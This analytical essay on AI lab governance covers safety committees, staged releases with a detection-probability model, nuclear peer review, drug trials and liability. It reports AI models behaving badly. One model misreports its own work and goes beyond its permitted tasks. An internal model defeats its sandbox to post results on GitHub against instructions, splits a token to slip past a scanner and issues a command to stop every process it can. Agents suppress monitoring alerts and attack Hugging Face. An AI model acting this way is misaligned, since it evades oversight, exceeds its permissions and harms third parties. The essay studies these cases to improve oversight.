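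The bank had also changed the assumptions in its own models, which made its risks look smaller without reducing them. An AI lab could similarly make a model look less risky by switching to an easier test. A limit does little if the people it constrains can change the measurement, so someone outside the team that built the model should have to approve changes to the test as well as to the limit.

Both reviews exist only because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often an unfixed finding leads to disaster. Other banks had open warnings and survived, and nobody convened a panel on refineries that had similar backlogs but never exploded. The two cases do show that neither a large company's own audits nor a regulator's legal powers ensure that someone fixes the problem in time.

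### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman, in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, it announced a new version of the committee without him, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The new committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) also describes a Safety Advisory Group, closer to daily work, which assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

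The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware News (2025) lists the same power among the terms Delaware obtained. Kolter told The Associated Press (Fortune, 2025) that the committee's concerns extend beyond catastrophes to the whole range of safety issues with widely used AI, which would include a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

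The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can use a power to halt a release only if it hears about the problem in time, whereas a right of approval would make the company wait for the committee's decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said publicly what counts as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell which launches need approval, or whether internal use of a model ever does.

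Other terms are meant to protect the committee from commercial pressure. The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board, but may attend its board meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly get. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back, so it remains unclear what would happen if the company's managers refused.

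The committee may also lack the means to find problems for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own, although the memorandum requires the company to provide the personnel the nonprofit reasonably needs. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who didn't sit on the for-profit company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to name another. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' behaviour before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

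The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less direct. Schuett describes the trust as able to elect and remove some of the company's board members. Anthropic said in its 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

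Under that design, the trustees can't halt a particular launch. If they thought one was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace those they had chosen, which could easily take longer than three weeks. The trust is better suited to correcting a pattern of bad decisions. Charnock and colleagues name both the trust and OpenAI's committee as places to send unresolved findings, but the committee's powers are more useful when a finding is urgent.

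### Four decisions at AI labs

Four cases show how labs have treated their own checks when a launch or a competitive position was at stake.

| Case | Check in place | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | A joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board was supposed to approve major releases | Microsoft reportedly began the test without approval |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | OpenAI had promised to test models for dangerous abilities | Staff reportedly had about a week to do it before a launch date already set |
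| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Anthropic made the promise conditional |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal standard for safety and alignment | OpenAI cancelled the planned release |

The first case comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, whose account The New York Times published in June 2024. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing an early GPT-4 before the safety board approved it, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout after it found out. Microsoft initially disputed the account. If Kokotajlo was right, Microsoft could ignore the board's right of approval without consequences.

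In the second case, the testers did their work, but late. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Even if the tests were adequate, a bad result would have gone to people who had already committed to a launch date, and they would have needed unusual determination to act on it.

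On paper, Anthropic's pledge was the strongest of these checks. Schuett notes that the early safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. He adds that these commitments were weak because a pause would cost so much that the people involved would have strong incentives to decide the safeguards were good enough.

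In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones may simply take the lead. This is a serious argument, and a pledge to pause wouldn't protect anyone if staff would have found a way around it. But the new condition weakens the pledge most when competition is close, which is also when a lab is most tempted to take risks.

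The change also shows that the decision belonged to Anthropic's board, which has to approve changes to the framework. The pledge therefore bound the company's staff but not its directors. A commitment that the company can rewrite by itself lasts only as long as the directors want to keep it.

### Whether OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

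With this decision, OpenAI made a significant sacrifice in response to a safety finding, a day before its annual developer conference. This is the only one of the four cases in which the finding clearly determined the outcome. It's less clear that anything obliged OpenAI to make that decision.

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment involve "a trade-off" and the model "didn't quite meet the bar". People usually say such things about a judgement, though they might also say them about narrowly missing a fixed limit. The press accounts mention no numerical threshold and no action by the Safety and Security Committee. The Preparedness Framework's critical levels concern biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research, and the reported problems with Astra don't fit neatly into any of them.

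OpenAI also had reasons besides safety to scrap the release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported that the company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and had more on the way. OpenAI therefore had other models to sell. It had also been under scrutiny since the attack on Hugging Face, and a model that exceeded its permissions while customers were using it would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous.

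The public evidence therefore suggests that the decision was discretionary. The committee could have halted the release if managers had wanted to go ahead. Managers may have expected it to, in which case its authority affected the decision even though nobody used it. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing who proposed the decision, what standard the model failed and who could have overruled it.

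Discretion helps when a problem falls outside the published thresholds. None of them covered a model that misreports its own work, so a company that looked only at its thresholds might have released this one. But this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model failed in the same way when OpenAI had no substitute to sell and a rival was about to launch.

The decision also applied only to the release. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but he described the "extremely high bar" as applying when it ships them to users. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

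## What each stage of a staged release depends on

A staged release gives a model to a few users first, so the problems they run into do little harm. The lab can then fix or withdraw the model before everyone else gets it. This works only if somebody at the lab notices the problems and can halt or undo the release.

### How much a small stage can reveal

An invented example shows how the size of a stage and the quality of monitoring affect what a lab learns. Suppose a model has a flaw that appears once per 100,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using the model for one day. Let r be this rate, q the share of cases that monitoring catches, and N the number of user-days in the stage. On any one user-day, the chance of a case that the lab catches is r × q. The chance of catching none in the whole stage is (1 − rq)ᴺ, which is very close to exp(−r × q × N) when r is small. So the chance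 that the stage reveals the flaw is

1 − exp(−r × q × N).

| Size of stage | Monitoring catches every case | Monitoring catches three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 user-days | 9.5% | 3% |
| 300,000 user-days | 95% | 59% |

With the weaker monitoring, the lab would need a million user-days for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If its monitoring caught every case, the lab would need only 300,000 and would expose far fewer people.

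A small stage without incidents is weak evidence of safety. If the lab initially puts the chance that the model has the flaw at 50%, 10,000 uneventful user-days with the weaker monitoring should lower its estimate only to 49%. After 300,000 uneventful user-days with perfect monitoring, the estimate should be about 5%.

A small stage also limits the harm done while the lab is responding. Suppose the lab takes three days to notice a case, understand it and switch the model off. With a million daily users, the flaw appears ten times a day, so about 30 more people encounter it before the switch-off. With 1,000 daily users, it appears about once in 100 days, so a second case in that time is unlikely. But if a single case would be a disaster, a small stage only makes the disaster less likely to happen soon, and the lab has to find the flaw by testing.

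### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats all users as alike. Suppose the flaw affects only novices, once per 100,000 user-days, and novices account for 1% of user-days in the first stage. A stage of 300,000 user-days then contains only 3,000 that could reveal the flaw, so even perfect monitoring would have about a 3% chance of finding it. Labs often begin with experts, so this problem is likely to be common.

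Attackers can also choose when to act. Someone who has found a way around a model's safeguards has good reason not to use it while the lab is closely watching a few thousand accounts. If attackers wait for the full launch, the lab will see none of their attacks during the early stages, however long those stages last. A lab can partly make up for this by asking red teamers to attack the model during each stage, though they may not think of the same tricks as real attackers.

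A count of user-days doesn't show how long each person used the model or how quickly misuse can spread. If a chatbot harms people only after weeks of daily conversation, 10,000 people using it for one day won't reveal the problem, but 100 people using it for 100 days might. Once one user posts a successful trick online, thousands may copy it the same day, so the rate of misuse in an early stage can be a poor guide to the rate later.

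### CrowdStrike's missing stage

Software companies that skip the early stages of a staged release can do a lot of damage quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers crashed.

CrowdStrike's customers could already stage new versions of its program, for example by keeping most of their computers one version behind. But the faulty update was a file that the existing program used to recognise a type of attack, and CrowdStrike sent such files to everyone at once to protect customers quickly. An automated checker was supposed to catch bad files, but a bug in the checker let this one through.

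A very small first stage would probably have caught the fault. If the update crashed even half of the computers that received it, the chance of at least one crash in a trial on ten computers would have been 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The monitoring could also have been very simple, since it's easy to notice that a computer has stopped working.

Reversing the release was much harder. Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it, but many that had kept crashing on restart before they could download a fix. Staff had to repair them by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

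An AI lab could make a similar mistake by staging its new models but not other changes. A new filter, a change to the model's standing instructions, or wider permissions for an agent can alter what a system does as much as a new model can. If the lab makes such a change for all users at once, its launch procedure for models won't help.

### What a stage needs

A lab can't learn from a stage without monitoring it. If q is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of users. Basic monitoring can be enough when users have a reason to complain, such as a model that keeps losing their work. But someone who is getting help with a cyberattack won't report it, so the lab has to look for misuse itself.

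To reverse a stage, a lab has to keep the previous version available, know which customers depend on the new one, and have someone on duty with authority to withdraw it. Otherwise, the lab can still use what it learns to cancel the next stage, but can't undo the current one.

The lab also needs criteria for moving to the next stage. As with thresholds for evaluations, staff should choose them before they see the results. The criteria should include a minimum amount of use, because otherwise a stage in which hardly anyone used the model would count as a success. By the formula, a stage needs roughly 3/(r × q) user-days for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw with rate r. Criteria aren't strictly a prerequisite, since a bad enough failure will stop a launch without them, but they matter more when the results are ambiguous.

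How much vetting a stage needs depends on its purpose. Some labs restrict a model mainly so that defenders, such as banks and hospitals, can find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same model. This requires vetting to keep attackers out of the first group, but it doesn't require monitoring or the ability to withdraw the model. Careful vetting also makes the first users less like the later ones, so the lab may learn little from this stage about how the public will use the model.

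Vetting doesn't help if someone steals a vetted user's login. Suppose (with invented figures) that each organisation with access has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an intruder reach the model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one intrusion in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 48% with 650. As a programme grows, each organisation therefore needs better security to keep the total risk constant.

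### Why published weights can't be staged in the same way

Once people have their own copies of a model's weights, the lab can no longer withdraw the model or monitor most of its use. The lab can learn from hosting the model first, but it should require stronger evidence before releasing the weights than it did before hosting.

OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in stages. After the smallest version, it published the weights of the 355-million-parameter version in May 2019, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. If people had begun using the May version to produce propaganda, OpenAI could have held back the August version but couldn't have recalled the weights it had already published.

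OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it couldn't see what people did with their own copies of the model, so its chance of detecting misuse was probably low. The model turned out to be too weak for undetected misuse to do much harm.

A lab can delay access to a capability only until somebody else offers it, so OpenAI did not fully control its release schedule. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the researchers Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 worth of computing.

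### Three models that went to defenders first

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave selected organisations access to a new model first, largely because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. All three kept the weights private, so they could still change or withdraw access.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company offered the model to nearly 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

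Anthropic chose partners whose software would be especially dangerous if an attacker controlled it. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* quotes Anthropic's estimate that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, used the model to find about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

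Anthropic said that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), the company thought the harder part was now to verify and disclose the flaws, then write and install patches. The number of flaws found therefore overstates how much safer the software had become. A defender who has found 400 flaws but fixed only 50 by the time attackers get a similar model has used only part of the head start.

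OpenAI combined a fast public launch of GPT-6 Astra with a slower release of its dangerous capabilities. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cyberattacks. It planned to make Astra widely available soon, but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and give other users a version that refused more requests. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would have it within days.

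OpenAI based its decision to launch Astra on tests and safeguards. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Software also checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and stops suspicious activity automatically. OpenAI warned that this software would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, so it would hinder some of the people a head start should help.

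Astra's fuller cyber abilities are available through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has two tiers. OpenAI recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to most security teams. Individual applicants must have a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations that do work such as testing whether they can break into their own systems. After approval, an administrator still has to enable access, and users have to switch it on for particular requests.

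TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that security companies can now build the models into products and services for their own clients, so the programme also reaches organisations that OpenAI has not approved directly. OpenAI presumably has to rely on the security companies to notice suspicious clients.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to members of its Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had introduced the programme four weeks earlier, when it already had more than 650 partners, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology companies. Members may give access only to their own security teams and must use protections such as multi-factor authentication. They may not resell or share this access, according to Business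 Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give Fairwind members and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. The first stage had fewer users than the later public release, but also fewer safeguards. Google could learn from it how useful Argon was to defenders and what went wrong when they used it, but not how well the guardrails would hold up against public users.

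### What made the companies widen access

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Nearly 50 organisations | A limited set of organisations | Fairwind members |
| Next group | About 150 more organisations | Paying ChatGPT users and developers | Paying subscribers and developers |
| Interval | About two months | Planned as days | About two weeks |
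| Stated basis for wider access | More sectors need protection; public release needs new safeguards | Tests and safeguards completed before launch | Testers' feedback and stronger safeguards |
| Access still limited after widening | The whole model | Advanced cyber work | The version without cyber guardrails |

Astra's first stage had little chance to affect the second, because OpenAI announced when it began the limited release that wider access would follow within days. If 1,000 people had used the model for four days, even perfect monitoring would have had only a 4% chance of revealing the flaw in the earlier example. A stage this short can still catch a failure like CrowdStrike's, which appears almost immediately. For rarer problems, OpenAI had to rely on what it had learned before the launch.

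OpenAI released the dangerous capabilities more slowly. In September it said that Daybreak Blue users would get access after the first group of testers. In late November, according to OpenAI, Blue users could get reduced refusals on Astra only if they worked in an organisation approved for Red. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that Astra's successor required Red approval for every user who wanted reduced refusals. Keeping that limit was costly because OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

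Google had more time to learn between stages. When it announced Argon, internal and external red teams had tested the model's safeguards, and Google was still adjusting the guardrails with feedback from early testers. It had also joined the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. About two weeks later it opened the model to paying developers and subscribers, though Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people using Gemini for free had to wait. Google also said it would admit hundreds more Fairwind partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

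Anthropic came closest to naming a condition for public release. In June it said it would not make Mythos-level capabilities generally available until it had highly robust safeguards against misuse, which it had yet to develop. But Anthropic itself would decide when they were robust enough. It also faced outside time pressure, because it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without such safeguards.

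Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told SC Media that Anthropic was "rehearsing the general rollout" with one group at a time. This is useful only if poor results at one stage can delay the next. Press accounts of the three launches mention no criteria for widening access, such as a number of users, days or incidents. The companies may have had such criteria internally. If they published them, outsiders could check whether each stage had met them before access widened.

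A lab can also restrict access again after release. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend its publicly released Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models in June. Anthropic could comply because it hosted the models. The suspension is evidence that a lab can withdraw hosted models quickly, but not that Anthropic's own monitoring would have led it to withdraw them, since the government forced the decision.

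Anthropic has continued to restrict some versions. On 30 November, it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026), nearly eight months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. Even if nothing goes wrong, a long series of careful stages gives defenders who join late less of a head start.

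### The stage before the first customer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was letting a limited number of employees use it under monitoring.

During one internal test, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, following the instructions of the public contest on which the test was based. It first spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

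OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own. Nobody was harmed, but if the model had posted a dangerous technique or somebody's private data, a lab hosting it could have prevented further leaks by switching it off, but couldn't have undone that one.

In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a code that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, a monitor that judged actions one at a time would have had a low q for this kind of behaviour, however many actions it checked.

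OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The user then decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI's judgment is reasonable given the result, but the result might have been worse on a faster machine.

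Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It didn't say how many employees used the model or how many tasks they ran, so readers can't judge how reassuring that is. The replay also used situations OpenAI already knew about, and a monitor could do well on those and still miss a new kind of failure.

Even so, this is the clearest of the 2026 cases in which a small stage worked as intended. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour, limited use revealed it, and the company stopped, made changes and checked them before starting again. OpenAI concluded that testing before deployment must go with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. I think this evidence supports treating both as essential parts of a staged release.

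The improvements protected only the places where OpenAI applied them. OpenAI published this account nine days after agents in a separate internal test began attacking Hugging Face. After the attack, it paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back a larger training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. By September, *Path to Astra* treated unauthorised actions by a model as a risk during development as well as after release.

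Labs can also overlook a stage because of how they classify it. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google's safety framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, not as a public deployment. That classification makes sense for a few well-guarded laboratories, but it is harder to defend if Google also applies it to hundreds of Fairwind members, who can use a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. A release can be risky even without public access, because the risk depends on what the model will do and how well its users protect it.

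### What drug trials add

Drug companies have released new products in stages for decades, under much stricter rules than AI labs. A phase 1 trial typically gives a drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually involves between 300 and 3,000. Monitoring continues after approval because even 3,000 people are too few to reveal rare side effects reliably. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case.

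Each phase of drug testing is meant to answer a different question. A trial in healthy volunteers can show whether a dose is tolerable, but not whether the drug cures a disease, because the volunteers don't have it. An AI lab could likewise state what it wants to learn from each stage of a release. For example, it could use one stage to learn whether a model helps vetted defenders fix software, and a later one to learn how well its filters work against ordinary users.

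A trial in London in March 2006 showed why researchers also need to wait between exposures. Staff gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy men, starting the doses about ten minutes apart. All six became dangerously ill within hours but survived. Waiting to see how the first man reacted would probably have spared most of the others. An expert review for the British government recommended that future trials of this kind leave enough time between the first doses. A pause in an AI release likewise helps only if it is long enough for problems to appear.

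Many large trials also have an independent data-monitoring committee, made up of outside experts without a significant stake in the result. During the trial, they can see which patients received the drug and how each group is doing, information the company usually can't see. The committee can then recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

In December 2006 such a committee recommended that Pfizer stop a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients. Of those taking the drug, 82 had died, compared with 51 in a control group of about the same size. The difference of 31 is about 2.7 times its standard error (√(82 + 51) ≈ 11.5), so it was unlikely to be due to chance. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug, on which it had reportedly spent about $800 million.

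Without the comparison group, 82 deaths among thousands of people with heart disease might not have looked unusual. Labs usually have no comparison group when they widen access to a model, though they could create one by randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one. This would help them measure accidents and unwanted behaviour. It would be less useful for measuring attacks because, unlike side effects, attackers can wait until no one is watching.

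Committees also often have rules that require stronger evidence to stop a trial early, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If researchers check accumulating data five times, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm during the trial. An AI lab may reasonably accept more false alarms, since pausing a software launch usually does less harm than abandoning a useful drug, but it should decide this before the launch.

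A clinical trial's data-monitoring committee normally only advises the company, which makes the final decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, because it can halt a release. But the trial committee has a schedule for looking at the data and people to analyse it. A lab could give its own committee the same by requiring a report on use, incidents and monitoring failures at the end of each stage, and by not starting the next stage until the committee has read it.

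## Laws, insurers and regulators behind outside evaluation

A lab can give its safety committee a timetable and staff, but it can't pass a liability law, license its own auditors or create a regulator with power over its rivals. If external evaluation is more valuable where such institutions exist (the institutional complementarity described earlier), the lab has to wait for others to act. The American nuclear industry is probably the best-studied case of companies evaluating one another with the support of such institutions.

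### How nuclear plants inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from nuclear executives' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry.

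INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks, roughly every two years. The team includes INPO employees and experienced staff on loan from other nuclear companies. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. They then present their findings to the company's chief executive. The company replies with a plan for correcting the problems, and the next team checks whether the company has corrected them.

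In the 1980s INPO also began rating plants from 1 to 5. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives everyone's ratings, with the companies named. Rees found that this embarrassed the executives near the bottom, whose colleagues also told them that their plants endangered everyone else's. They had the power to improve their plants, since a chief executive can pay for new equipment or replace a plant manager.

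Insurance gave companies a financial reason to take part in INPO. The utilities' mutual insurers made membership a condition of cover, and later considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, requires operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO would have had trouble staying in business. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers.

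Unlike INPO, the NRC could shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the management of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for several years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure failed here until the regulator used its power, although INPO's long record of criticism probably made it harder for the executives to blame the problems on a few operators.

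The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO may deserve much of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, and every plant was subject to both, so their effects are hard to separate. The system also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had been growing for years while both organisations were inspecting the plant.

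### The price of secrecy

INPO keeps its evaluations and ratings confidential. Defenders of this policy argue that staff speak more freely to visiting peers if their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But people living near a badly rated plant can't find out its rating, and outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient.

Critical Mass, a project of the consumer group Public Citizen, sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' (INPO) reports on incidents at plants. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold the reports, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and might stop doing so if they became public.

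This secrecy was easier to defend because the NRC ran its own inspections, published much of what it found, and could read INPO's evaluations at the plants. If an AI evaluator reported only to a lab and its rivals, the public would have no comparable source of information.

### What AI lacks

American AI labs need no operating licence, and no insurer requires them to be evaluated to stay in business. They also compete much more directly than the nuclear companies of the 1980s, most of which were regional monopolies that could pass many costs on to their customers. A utility lost little by showing a visiting engineer how it maintained its pumps, but an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training runs might learn things that would help OpenAI compete with Anthropic. Regular exchanges of this kind could also raise antitrust problems.

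INPO could also draw peer reviewers from dozens of companies with similar reactors, whereas there are only a few frontier AI labs, and their methods change much faster. Nuclear staff mostly agreed on what good operation looked like, partly because many had trained in the US Navy, while AI researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model is deceiving them.

Like nuclear companies, AI labs have some shared interest in each other's safety, because a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them. But a lab can also gain customers from a rival's accident. The Frontier Model Forum does not give its members ratings like INPO's.

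### Who pays when a model does harm

Liability law, insurance and evaluation can each be worth little without the others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm to other people, and that a $4 million evaluation would reduce the chance to 1%. The evaluation would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth the cost.

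The evaluation saves the lab $10 million if the lab has to pay for all the harm it causes. If courts make the lab pay for only 30% of that harm, the evaluation saves it $3 million, too little to give it a financial reason to buy one.

Now suppose the lab has to pay for all of the harm but buys insurance. If the insurer charges every lab the same premium, the evaluation saves the lab nothing, so insurance has removed the incentive that liability created. The insurer can restore it by charging $20 million without an evaluation and $10 million with one, ignoring its own costs. But it can only offer that discount if it trusts the evaluation. It couldn't have trusted the old pollution audits in Gujarat, where a clean report revealed almost nothing. And if the lab were liable for only 30% of the harm, the discount would be only $3 million, so insurance can't make up for weak liability.

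Liability and insurance don't work well for the largest disasters. A lab with $100 billion in assets loses everything whether it causes $200 billion of harm or $2 trillion, and insurers limit what they will cover. Someone needs the power to intervene before harm on that scale happens.

The insurance market for AI is also unsettled. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also recommend that governments buying frontier AI require the developer to have explicit cover for those risks. Procurement rules could also require an audit, which would give labs a commercial reason to accept one before any general law required it.

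### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, beginning the first big test of a lab's liability for its internal testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The office says OpenAI's conduct created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

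AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general also alleges the attack was one of 80 known incidents. The complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

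OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesman, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

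California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the state is seeking monitoring systems, secure testing environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each alleged incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, so the ordered changes would matter far more to a company of its size.

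The case may affect how willing labs are to invite evaluators. OpenAI cites the independent report in its defence, which suggests outside scrutiny can help a lab that is later sued. But the complaint also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Another lab's lawyers might conclude it is safer not to look for such problems, or at least not to record them.

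Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. They would limit these protections to auditors who follow good practice, and would still let victims bring claims. If the protections also shielded the lab from liability for an accident, the lab would have less reason to fix what the auditor found.

### What the current rules require

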